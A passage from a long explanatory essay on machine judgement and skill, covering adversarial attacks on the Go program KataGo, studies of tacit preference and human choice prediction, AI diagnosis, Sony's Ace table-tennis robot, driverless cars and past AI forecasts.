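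Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether the weakness could be repaired. KataGo's developer had already been starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions that showed the attack. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary a little further, and it won 65 per cent of games against KataGo's December 2023 version when KataGo searched 4,096 steps. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, the adversary won 27 per cent when KataGo searched 16 times as much. A later adversary won 56 per cent against the May 2024 version even with the larger search. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, the gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.

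They then trained the program against the newest adversary, and a new adversary against the improved program, for nine rounds. The final program almost always beat the earlier adversaries, but lost 42 per cent of its games to the last one at the greatest search depth. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the program, won 81 per cent of games when the program searched 512 steps. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 steps, so the defence made the attack harder.

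Most strong Go programs use a type of network that examines small patches of the board and combines them, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why they misjudge large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a program around a different type, called a vision transformer, and trained it only on its own games. It reached professional strength but still lost 78 per cent of its games to an adapted adversary. They suspect the training is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never reach the positions that would correct its mistake. Training methods with a wider range of opponents might do better, but they did not test any.

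Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition help explain the failure. Go is perfectly regular and gives clear feedback, but KataGo had little practice with rings of this sort because its usual opponent did not exploit them. Retraining on added examples was not enough. A novice who has seen one cyclic attack can recognise the next, even if the stones inside the ring are arranged differently, but each variation was partly new to the retrained programs. KataGo's judgement is better than a champion's in nearly every game, but it does not group positions as people do.

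### Measuring preferences that people cannot state

A Go program can work out who won a game, but nobody can calculate whether a short story is gripping, and readers who agree that it is may struggle to say why. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of such judgement people can put into words. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, gathered 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts from mathematics, software, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. They recorded what had happened to each text instead of asking volunteers for opinions. For example, they recorded whether a conference accepted a paper, an editor chose a story for a magazine, or readers voted for a joke. They made 42 prediction tasks from these outcomes.

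They divide the preference P for a text X into four parts:

P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + ε(X)

V is the part that a program can check, and A is the part that people can state as a written criterion but a program cannot check. T is preference that people share but that neither programs nor criteria capture, and ε is noise and personal taste. For example, if the question is whether a scientific paper will be widely cited, a program could check whether its experiments are reproducible, and a written criterion could be whether it compares its method with suitable alternatives. T might include the elegance of the presentation.

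To estimate these parts, Spangher and colleagues compared three predictors on each task:

- Programs alone. For a proposed change to some software, a program can check whether tests that used to fail now pass.
- Programs plus written criteria. A language model reads each text and scores it against criteria such as whether a story's rhythm holds when someone reads it aloud.
- A trained model. The researchers took a language model with about eight billion adjustable numbers and trained it on the texts and their outcomes. They tried it with and without the scores from the programs and criteria, and used the better result.

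The measure of success was how often a predictor ranked a text that people preferred above one they did not, using texts from outside the training set. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

One of the tasks concerns readers' votes on short stories in a Reddit forum. Programs scored 0.609, programs plus written criteria scored 0.665, and the trained model scored 0.792, which is 0.292 better than guessing. Programs account for 0.109 of that gain and written criteria add 0.056. The remaining 0.127, a little under 44 per cent of the gain, comes from what the model learned and the researchers could not state. The trained model still ranks about one pair in five the wrong way round, so all three predictors miss much of what moves readers to vote.

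The equation adds its parts together, but ranking scores do not strictly add up. Spangher and colleagues repeated the analysis in bits, a unit of information that does add up, and the predictors came out in the same order in 40 of 47 datasets.

The table gives some of their other results. The last column shows the gap as a share of what the trained model predicted beyond chance.

| What the predictors had to predict | Programs | Programs plus criteria | Trained model | Gap |
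|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' votes for short stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 44% |
| Citations of academic papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 42% |
| Acceptance of a proposed software change | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 28% |
| Readers' votes for jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 15% |
| Whether a US agency answered a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 12% |
| Accepted answers to mathematics questions | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 8% |

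Fiction and academic peer review were the hardest to capture in written criteria, with typical gaps of 34 to 39 per cent. In software, mathematics, journalism and law, criteria and programs usually captured at least 85 per cent of what the trained model could predict. Criteria such as misdirection did well on jokes, though a program could check few of these criteria. This surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words.

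Who makes the judgement also matters. Choices by expert selectors were the easiest to capture in words, and votes by large communities were the hardest. Best-of lists for fiction showed no gap. Across 28 tasks, the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (correlation 0.46), which Spangher and colleagues say fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. This support is weak, because the number of judges mostly reflects whether an editor or a crowd made the decision.

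### Whether the gap is tacit knowledge

A gap of this kind could simply mean that the researchers had missed some good criteria. They borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If the search for extra criteria has raised the score by G, and a share μ of the proposals in its last round were new, then the criteria still missing should add at most

G × μ / (1 − μ).

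For instance, if the search had added 0.02 and a fifth of the last proposals were new, the missing criteria could add no more than 0.005. This assumes that the search finds the most useful criteria first. Spangher and colleagues checked the formula by applying it to the early rounds of completed searches and comparing its predictions with what later rounds had found. It was unreliable after one round but held once a search was well under way. The missing criteria could not come close to filling the gap for story votes, but they might fill it completely in four other tasks, including predicting which BBC stories became most-read.

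Spangher and colleagues also tried stronger language models as judges, better-worded criteria and other ways of combining the scores, but none of these closed the gaps. A harder problem is that a trained model may rely on clues unrelated to quality, such as signs of when someone posted a text. In their strictest check, the researchers removed from the trained model's score everything that such clues could predict. The trained model then stayed ahead of the written criteria in only three of 13 tasks, including story votes and citations. For acceptance at ICLR, an AI conference, its score fell from 0.777 to 0.654, just below the 0.668 the criteria had reached. The researchers consider this check too severe, since a longer story may also be a better one. That is a fair point, but the result still makes the gap for conference papers much less certain than the one for stories.

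Another test suggests what some of the unstated knowledge might be. Spangher and colleagues told the criteria-based predictor how the most similar earlier texts had fared. This closed 46 per cent of the gap for citations, 12 per cent for story votes and 7 per cent for ICLR decisions. A trained model that predicts citations may therefore be relying partly on which topics are popular. The researchers count familiarity with a field's past work as part of what a newcomer absorbs from it, but someone who thinks of tacit judgement as a sense of quality may find this kind of knowledge less impressive.

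Spangher and colleagues say they have not shown that the gap is tacit knowledge as a person holds it, and that they reached that interpretation only by ruling out alternatives. No specialist wrote criteria for the study. A language model proposed some and others came from published guidance, so an experienced editor might have written better ones. The outcomes are also imperfect evidence of preference, since citations measure attention as well as merit.

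The gap matters in practice, whatever causes it. When the trained model and the criteria-based predictor picked different papers as the most likely to be highly cited, the trained model was right 4.4 times as often. Developers increasingly train language models to satisfy written criteria, and Spangher and colleagues worry that this will push the models' writing away from what readers like but cannot describe. They have not yet tested this with a training experiment.

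They also speculate that machines may never surpass people at tasks that depend most on tacit knowledge, such as creative writing. As an example of knowledge that must stay unstated, they cite Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch, who pointed out that no fixed recipe can produce a genuine love letter. The results give little support to "never". The learned model gained most over written criteria on fiction, which suggests that learning from examples captures some of what people cannot put into words. However, predicting which stories readers will like is easier than writing such a story, and the study did not test whether a model could write as well as the best authors.

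### Predicting a person's choices

The preference study predicts what groups reward, whereas *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) aims to predict what individual people do in psychology experiments. The researchers collected data from 160 experiments, including gambling games, memory tests and category-learning problems, in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices. They wrote each experiment out as plain text, then further trained Llama, a language model from Meta, to predict each participant's next choice from the instructions and the choices so far. They named the resulting model Centaur, and *Nature* published the work in 2025.

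Psychologists usually write a separate mathematical model for each kind of task. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on better than these specialised models did. It also did well when a task's story or structure was changed, and on a kind of task that was missing from its training data. After the extra training, the model's internal activity predicted people's brain scans better. Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a single theory of the human mind.

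Critics accept that the model predicts well but dispute what this means. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues called it a model without a theory. They gave it a memory test in which people can usually repeat about seven digits, and it repeated more than 200. A model of how human memory works should fail where human memory fails. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues more generally that accurate prediction does not by itself explain behaviour.

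Wei Liu and Nai Ding examined what Centaur was using to make its predictions by removing the task description and leaving the record of a participant's earlier answers. In some experiments, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did. Participants' answers contain patterns, such as a tendency to repeat a choice, and a model can learn these without representing the problem the participant was trying to solve.

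Binz and colleagues reasonably reply that prediction can help researchers find explanations. If Centaur predicts people's choices in some task much better than a simple theory does, the theory has left something out, and researchers can look for it in the cases where the two predictions differ. Centaur can help psychologists in this way even if it does not work as the mind does.

A model can therefore predict human choices without copying the process behind them. Goldberg's formulas imitated clinicians, but no one supposed that the clinicians did the same arithmetic. Evidence about the process has to come from situations where different processes would give different results. Researchers can check whether the model makes the same mistakes as people, slows down on the same problems, or reaches the same limits under heavier load. Centaur fails this kind of test on memory for digits. Its match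 with brain scans is only weak evidence in its favour, because a model can carry information that helps to predict activity in a brain region without using that information as the region does.

### A language model and emergency physicians

Medical diagnosis is a much more demanding test of judgement, and it allows comparison with professionals. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI language model that works through a problem in text before it answers. The researchers gave the model written cases and compared its answers with those of hundreds of physicians, many of whom had taken part in earlier studies. Physicians marked the answers.

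Five of the cases asked what to do next for a patient, and the markers awarded points for each sensible decision. The model's median score was more than 85 per cent. Physicians with their usual reference sources scored 34 per cent, and physicians who could consult GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 41 per cent. The new model was no better than GPT-4 at estimating how likely a disease was before and after a test result.

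Written cases are tidier than real ones because their writers have already chosen which facts to include. A later version of the study added fewer than 80 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The model and two experienced physicians each received the text in the patient's record at three points: on arrival, after a doctor's first examination, and on admission to the hospital. Two other physicians scored the diagnoses without knowing which had come from the model. On arrival, when the record contained the least information, the model gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it for about two-thirds of the patients, compared with roughly half for each physician. The difference was smaller at admission.

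This is good evidence that the model could match or beat experienced physicians at one task, diagnosing from text. But the Boston physicians had an unusual handicap, because they had only the record and could not see the patient or ask a question. The nurses who noticed infections in premature babies were looking at the babies. Some of the text in the records also depended on human judgement, since a nurse or doctor had decided what was worth writing down. The patients came from a single hospital, and the study did not test whether they would have fared better if their doctors had followed the model's advice. OpenAI's newer models may well score higher on the same records, but that would not show whether patients benefit. Brodeur and colleagues call for trials in which doctors use such a model during care.

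The results also don't show how the model reached its diagnoses. It might recognise a stored pattern, as Simon thought experts do, or combine many weak clues in a way that no physician would. Its intermediate text helps somewhat, but people can be wrong about what caused their hunches, and a model's account may be wrong too. The scores also aren't evidence about whether the model has anything like the unease a nurse feels at a cot.

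Average scores can also hide rare, serious failures. KataGo's record against ordinary opponents did not reveal the cyclic attack, which researchers found only because they looked for ways to beat the program. One of the standards Tseng and colleagues set for a Go program is that nobody should be able to push it into a losing blunder that a human would not make. In a similar medical test, physicians would search for patients whom the model misdiagnoses but a competent doctor would not. A random sample of fewer than 80 emergency patients is too small to contain many such patients.

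## Robots and physical skill

Models that choose Go moves or diagnose patients from their records can take several seconds to answer, but physical skills require responding to events as they happen. People can seldom explain how they perform these skills. Papert and Dreyfus argued about one of them, table tennis, nearly sixty years ago.

### The ping-pong claim

In "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent" (*Review of Metaphysics*, September 1967), Dreyfus doubted, according to Papert, that a computer could swing a mechanical arm quickly enough to play ping-pong. Papert mocked this claim in 1968. He answered that engineers routinely work out whether a particular arm can meet a ball in flight, and that the philosophers Dreyfus cited had nothing to add.

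Dreyfus returned to the subject in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, where his doubts were more about arithmetic than about the strength or speed of an arm. A program that moves an arm has to locate the ball and the arm, then calculate a path that brings them together. Points that are close together in space can be far apart for an arm. A person who has just scratched her ear, for example, cannot reach the middle of her back by stretching a little further. Dreyfus thought that each extra joint made the calculation longer. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky had built a six-jointed arm by 1965, and Dreyfus repeated a rumour that nobody had yet programmed it to move at all. In ping-pong the computer must also finish calculating before the ball arrives. Dreyfus called the outlook "not very promising".

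That is milder than Papert's summary, but in the same chapter Dreyfus also made a stronger claim, that people, because they have bodies, can perform tasks beyond any robot that runs on programmed rules of thumb. He thought people acquire a skill without using geometry or physics. They wave a hand about, happen to touch something useful, and then follow a single principle, "Do that again."

Papert was right that engineering would settle the question. Dreyfus was right that calculating each stroke from explicit rules was a poor method, and his account of how people learn is fairly close to the trial-and-error training that engineers later used.

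### How Ace sees the ball

Sony's AI research division built Ace, a robot arm that plays table tennis against people. Peter Dürr and his colleagues described it in *Nature* in April 2026. Earlier table tennis robots had mostly faced beginners or amateurs, often with equipment that limited the speed and spin of the ball, according to Nature Asia's press summary, *ロボット工学:卓球ロボットが鮮やかなプレーを披露* (2026).

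Spin makes a ball curve in the air and kick when it bounces, so a player who misjudges it will usually miss or return the ball badly. In expert play the ball can travel faster than 20 metres a second and spin more than 160 times a second, according to Sony AI's *Ace Research Project*. Nine ordinary video cameras around the court each take 200 pictures a second, and Ace's software compares their views to work out the ball's position in three dimensions. Three other sensors, which are very fast because they record only changes in brightness, follow the ball through moving mirrors and a telephoto lens. Ace uses their data to calculate the spin from the movement of the logo printed on the ball.

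eWeek's *Sony’s Ping-Pong Robot ‘Ace’ Is Beating Elite Human Players* gives the robot's total delay between seeing and moving as 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for a person. At a constant 20 metres a second, a ball would travel about 40 centimetres during the robot's delay and 4.6 metres during the person's, which is longer than the 2.74-metre table. A human player therefore has to start moving before seeing much of the ball's flight, relying on cues such as the opponent's swing, while Ace can watch more of the flight before it moves.

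### Training in simulation

Dürr told the Associated Press that "there’s no way to program a robot by hand to play table tennis" (O'Brien, 2026, *Meet ‘Ace,’ the paddle-wielding robot who just beat humans at ping pong*). His team used reinforcement learning to train a neural network in simulation, where it controls a virtual arm and receives a score for each return. The starting situations come from recordings of human play, but the network finds its own strokes. Once trained, it adjusts the real arm's swing a thousand times a second.

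A network trained in simulation can learn to exploit the simulation's errors and then fail on a real table. Sony's engineers used physical formulas to model the ball's flight, its bounce on the table and its contact with the racket, then used machine learning to correct the formulas where they disagreed with measurements. The simulation contained the physics that Dreyfus thought a skilled player does without. The network does not solve these equations during a match, but it has learned from their results.

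The team handled serves separately. A search program tried many serving motions in simulation to find fast serves with a lot of spin, and the team kept those that also worked on the real robot. At first every simulated serve began with the same toss, and many failed on the real robot. For later matches the team varied the toss in simulation, and far fewer serves failed.

The arm has eight joints, two more than the arm in Dreyfus's rumour. In Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026), Dürr calls eight the minimum for competitive play, with three to place the racket, two to angle it, and three for the speed and strength of the shot.

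### The matches of April 2025

The *Nature* paper reports Ace's matches from April 2025 against seven players. Five were elite, meaning they had played for more than ten years and trained about 20 hours a week, and Ace beat three of them. The other two, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, play in Japan's professional league. Ace lost to both but won one game in those matches.

Ace scored 16 points directly from its serve against the elite players, who together scored eight from theirs. It returned more than 75 per cent of balls with spin of up to 450 radians a second, according to Sony AI (2026). That limit is about 72 turns a second, less than half the highest spin in expert play, so the figure doesn't cover the hardest balls to return.

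Ace also reacted quickly to balls that clipped the net, which are rare and hard to simulate. This bears on Dreyfus's doubts about new situations, because nobody could have prepared a separate response for each way a ball can come off a net. The variety is still narrow, since the result is always a ball in flight over a table of known size.

### The matches of 2026

In December 2025, Ace played two professionals and beat one, its first win against a professional. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the results of Ace's matches against eight more professionals from February to April 2026, each of up to three games. These are the company's own figures and, unlike the April 2025 results, were not in the *Nature* paper.

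| Date in 2026 | Opponent | Best world ranking | Ranking in April 2026 | Matches Ace won | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Nagao (woman) | 195 | None | 100% | No |
| 26 February | Shiomi (woman) | 32 | None | 75% | No |
| 4 March | Ono (man) | 296 | 357 | 0% | No |
| 18 March | Shiomi (woman) | 32 | None | 100% | No |
| 18 March | Okano (man) | 179 | 193 | 100% | No |
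| 25 March | Kihara (woman) | 13 | 26 | 100% | Yes |
| 25 March | Ryuzaki (man) | 99 | None | 33% | Yes |
| 25 March | Igarashi (man) | 211 | 223 | 50% | Yes |
| 21 April | Hirano (woman) | 5 | 31 | 100% | Yes |

Sony says at one point that licensed umpires officiated at all the matches, but says in a note to the results that five of the nine sessions were internal and had no external umpires. Their absence probably did not improve Ace's results much. Ace's only complete defeat came in an internal session, and it won every match against Kihara and Hirano, the two strongest women, with umpires present.

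Several opponents had fallen from their best ranking or were no longer ranked. Three-game matches also depend more on luck than the five- or seven-game matches usual in international singles. Even so, beating seven of eight professionals is a large advance on the results of a year earlier.

Most of Ace's improvement came from retraining. The engineers enlarged the network that controls its strokes to about 4.5 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than the eight billion in the language model that Spangher and colleagues trained on readers' preferences. They added a reward for getting the arm into a good hitting position early, and they added shots from matches against stronger players to the simulation. They also fitted stronger motors and made the robot more than four kilograms lighter. According to Sony AI, Ace has to keep playing better people to gain experience of how they play. Practice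 in simulation alone did not prepare Ace for professionals' shots, just as KataGo's practice against copies of itself did not prepare it for the cyclic attack.

### Billingsley's criticism

John Billingsley, a retired engineering professor who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, said he did not want to belittle the achievement, but he told the Associated Press that Sony's team had "gone at the task mob-handed, and used sledgehammer techniques". He thought a person with two eyes stood little chance against cameras that see everything.

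Michael Spranger, the president of Sony AI, says the team deliberately kept the speed and reach of Ace's arm comparable to a skilled athlete's. He thinks it would be easy to build a superhuman machine that sucked in the ball and fired it back faster than anyone could return it. He wanted Ace to win through decisions and tactics.

His answer deals with Ace's arm, but Billingsley's complaint is mainly about its vision. Human players judge spin by intuition, inferring it from a glimpse of the racket's movement without being able to explain how. Ace measures the spin, so its sensors replace part of a player's skill, much as a heat sensor could have replaced the fire commander's hunch. Sony could find out how much of Ace's success depends on its sensors by limiting it to two cameras at the height of a player's head, though the result would not matter to someone who only wants the ball returned.

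### An opponent that nobody could read

Miu Hirano, who has won two Olympic silver medals in the team event, found Ace hard to play partly because she could not tell what it was thinking. Against a person, she uses her last few serves to guess what the opponent expects. When she is ahead, she attacks more because she knows the other player is discouraged. With Ace, she said, "even if it makes a mistake, it just resets". Mayuka Taira, the professional who lost to it in December 2025, also said she could not sense which shots it disliked.

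Both women were describing how their skilled intuition failed outside the conditions in which they had learned it. Years of matches had taught them to read cues from faces, posture and mood, and Ace gives off none. It may also have little plan to read. For each shot, the software samples one of nine skills (three directions combined with three kinds of spin), which Sony does to make Ace less predictable. A person would find it hard to vary shots so evenly.

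Opponents can study Ace's other habits too. Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has both won and lost against Ace, noticed that when he served with complicated spin, its return was also complicated, but when he served a plain ball, the return was plainer and he could attack it. He thinks this is why he won. Dürr concedes that professionals are very good at finding an opponent's weaknesses, and says the team is still developing that ability in Ace.

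Apart from Shiomi, who came back three weeks later, each of Ace's opponents in 2026 played it on only one day. They had far less chance to find a flaw than the researchers who attacked KataGo, so nobody knows how well Ace would do against a professional who had practised against it for a month. Shiomi did worse the second time, which is weak evidence that familiarity doesn't help, since Ace may have improved in between.

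Hirano guessed that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men, because men with stronger serves and more power might break through its defence. The results support a difference between men and women but give little support to 50th place, since Ace lost every match it played against a man ranked 357th. Ace hits as hard as the professionals but cannot produce their most extreme spin.

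### Moravec's paradox

Ace reached this level about ten years after AlphaGo beat a professional at Go, though most people would call Go the more intellectual game. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this kind of reversal, now called Moravec's paradox, in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement.

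In 1972 Dreyfus remarked on the irony that computers did best at the "higher" rational functions once thought uniquely human, and worst at abilities people share with animals, such as recognising patterns. He quoted Simon, usually his opponent, as expecting engineers to automate a flexible central nervous system long before a flexible system for sensing, handling things and moving about. Dreyfus was more pessimistic than Simon, concluding that if abstract thought grows out of bodily skill, a machine without that skill would never think abstractly.

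Moravec explained the reversal by evolution. Animals have been under pressure to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and, he thought, not yet efficient. Walking across a cluttered room feels easy because the brain does a lot of work unconsciously, while arithmetic feels hard because the brain has no comparable machinery for it. On this account, how hard a task feels to people is a bad guide to how hard it will be for machines.

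Robots also have less to learn from. A Go program can play millions of games on perfect copies of the real board, and language models can train on a vast stock of writing. Robots have no comparable stock of recorded movement, and a mistake can break the robot or whatever it is holding. Simulation works for table tennis because a few equations describe a hard ball, a flat table and a racket quite well. It is much harder to write accurate equations for wet laundry or a bag of groceries that slip and squash.

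Moravec described the state of robotics in 1988 and gave a reason for it. He expected machines to catch up, and he did not prove a limit. Ace weakens Moravec's paradox for fast movements in a controlled setting, but much less for a child's ability to wander round an unfamiliar kitchen and pick things up.

### Whether skill in one game carries over

Peter Stone, the chief scientist at Sony AI, says that Ace "opens the door to an entirely new class of real-world applications". Dürr suggests that similar techniques could help in manufacturing and service robots. There is some evidence that the techniques carry over, since the table tennis team built on Sony AI's earlier work, which used reinforcement learning to train a program that drives better than people in the video game *Gran Turismo*.

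Ace's network controls one arm at one kind of table, and nothing Sony has published suggests that it could hit a tennis ball. Sony's engineers needed new sensors, a new arm, a new simulation and several years to move the method from racing to table tennis. A person who plays table tennis well, by contrast, starts tennis with an advantage.

In August 2026, roughly human-shaped robots played table tennis and tennis at a competition in Beijing. *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (Global Times, 2026) reports that a robot made by the Chinese company AgiBot rallied with Ding at table tennis. The table tennis robots at the competition had no vision of their own and relied on ten cameras around the table to track the ball. *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (Global Times, 2026) reports that another company's robot traded forehands and backhands with Zheng,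 a former tennis champion, fell on its back when she sent it a high ball, and got up within seconds. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and these were displays for an audience, so the reports are better evidence that the robots could rally than of how well they would do in a contest.

One of the two methods Autor described for getting past Polanyi's paradox is to arrange the surroundings so that the machine has less to judge. The cameras around the table are an example. Ace relies on this method too, but a robot in an unfamiliar house has to work without it.

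Several companies are trying to build general-purpose robot models for such places. These models take in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the dishes in the sink", and produce movements. Most of the training data come from people who guide robots through tasks by remote control. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot using its model π0.5 could clear dishes and tidy bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. In the company's experiments, a model trained in about 100 places did nearly as well in unfamiliar rooms as one trained in those rooms. This suggests that variety in training helps with new places, though the evidence comes from the company that makes the model. Physical Intelligence also said that π0.5 often made mistakes, both in deciding what to do next and in its movements. A robot clearing a table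 can also move slowly and try again, which it cannot do in table tennis.

### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks much of this work lacks essential data about touch. His September 2025 essay "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity" criticised companies that hope to teach robots to use their hands by showing them large amounts of video of people at work. Video shows where the fingers go but not what they feel. Human hands contain about 17,000 touch receptors, many of them in the fingertips. Brooks described experiments by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson in which a person with numb fingertips took several times as long to pick up and light a match, although she could see it.

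Brooks also argued that learning from examples has worked for speech and images because engineers had already spent decades developing ways to record them that keep what matters to human ears and eyes, which gave learned models good data to start from. No comparable tradition exists for touch, and he concluded that collecting more video will not make up for this.

Robots without a sense of touch can already do some delicate work. In 2024, Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding laundry using cameras and recordings of movements that people had guided. A robot can fold a shirt without knowing exactly how hard it is gripping, but striking a match or turning a key in a stiff lock depends much more on force. Robots can roughly estimate force from the effort of their own motors, but less precisely than a person can feel it with a fingertip.

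Engineers could fit robots with touch sensors and collect the missing data, and Brooks would probably not disagree. He argued that robots won't become dexterous if they are trained without touch data, which is a much weaker claim than saying machines can never be dexterous. People can test his claim by checking whether robots trained this way learn tasks such as lighting a match.

Ace does not help settle the dispute, because Brooks's doubts concern tasks in which the hand stays in contact with something and keeps adjusting. Table tennis is a skill of aiming and timing. The ball stays on the racket for only a millisecond or so, which is too short for touch to guide the stroke.

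### Driving

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of work that resists automation. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic judges the speed of the other cars, watches for pedestrians, and guesses what everyone will do. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules that would reproduce this behaviour, and said that putting such knowledge into software was enormously difficult "at present". Autor later named this argument Polanyi's paradox.

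In October 2010 Google revealed that its experimental cars had driven more than 140,000 miles with a person on board who could take over. Ten years later Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened a driverless service to the public around Phoenix. Its engineers combined detailed maps, cameras, radar and laser sensors with learned models that recognise what is on the road and predict where it will go, rather than finding the rules that Levy and Murnane had in mind.

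By September 2025 Waymo's cars had covered about 127 million miles without a driver. A study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, compared the cars' crashes over the first 56.7 million of those miles with estimates of how often human drivers crash in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. At junctions, where the driver in Levy and Murnane's example makes his turn, they had 96 per cent fewer crashes with other vehicles that injured someone.

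Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, and the human figures depend on police reports, which miss many minor crashes, so the figures need adjusting. Serious crashes are also rare, so the 85 per cent figure is very uncertain. In the United States a little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven, so 56.7 million miles is too few to tell much about deaths. The evidence on injuries is still strong for the places where the cars operate.

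Waymo's cars drive in parts of particular cities that the company has mapped and tested its cars in beforehand, and it adds cities one at a time. A person who learns to drive in Phoenix could probably manage in a rental car in Oslo in January.

The cars also get help from people. A car in a confusing situation can send a question to someone in a control centre, who answers it or suggests a route but does not steer. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Most human drivers edged across the junctions, but a number of Waymo's cars stopped in the road. Waymo explained that its cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation, and that so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. Turing's example of a case that no rulebook covers was also a faulty traffic light.

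Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had a far worse failure in the same city. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but struck her. The Cruise car then pulled over, as it was designed to do after many kinds of collision, and dragged her about 20 feet because its software had not detected that she was underneath. Almost any human driver would have known not to move the car. California suspended Cruise's permits, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

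## How predictions about machine abilities have turned out

Levy and Murnane qualified their doubts about driverless cars with the words "at present". Other forecasters named a date or said "never", so their predictions can now be checked. Their record is a rough guide to how far to trust new confident claims about machine intuition.

### Simon's ten-year predictions

In November 1957 Herbert Simon told a conference that there were already machines "that think, that learn and that create", and made four predictions for the next ten years. A digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about their characteristics.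 Dreyfus quoted the list in 1965 and hoped that researchers would meet in November 1967 to compare the predictions with reality.

None of the four had come true by then. The chess prediction came true in May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, in a six-game non-title match. This took nearly forty years instead of the ten Simon had allowed. Early results had encouraged him, since a program at Los Alamos had beaten a weak player on a reduced board in 1956. But in October 1960, according to Dreyfus, the program that Simon wrote with Newell and their colleague J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

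The music prediction is harder to judge. A computer at the University of Illinois had already composed a string quartet before Simon spoke. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard three pieces in the style of Bach and voted that the one by David Cope's program was the real Bach. But Simon predicted that critics would find aesthetic value in a computer's music, and a piece can fool an audience without having much aesthetic value. The prediction missed its deadline, and whether it has come true since is still debatable.

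The psychology prediction has failed most clearly. Most theories in the field are still verbal or statistical, although many psychologists came to describe the mind as processing information, and their talk of "storage" and "retrieval" might generously be counted as statements about programs. Even Centaur, the program that predicts people's choices in experiments, seemed to its critics to be a model without a theory.

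### Computer proofs and who has checked them

Judging whether a computer has proved an important new theorem, as predicted, requires deciding what counts as new and important. Around 1960, a program by Herbert Gelernter proved that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, without drawing any extra lines. Pappus had found this proof in about AD 300, as Dreyfus pointed out, but the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had failed to notice it. An OpenAI executive made a similar mistake in October 2025, when he announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found solutions that were already published.

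A better candidate came in 1996, when a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. Mathematicians could reasonably doubt that it was important in Simon's sense, but the problems that AI systems took on in 2026 were clearly important. The Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, chose seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offers a million dollars for solving each one.

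One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could, in the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had produced a proof that it could if an outside force pushes the fluid. The official statement of the problem allows such a force. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the Clay Institute said three days later that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried".

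OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from earlier ones. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean version does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The table shows the state of the main claims in late November 2026.

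| Claim | Date in 2026 | Independent checks | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations can break down under an outside force (OpenAI) | 8 September | Hansen's team thinks the Lean code contains a solution | A written paper that matches the code |
| Kakeya conjecture, about rotating a needle in a small space, holds in every dimension (OpenAI) | 26 October | Experts can study the released proof | A settled verdict |
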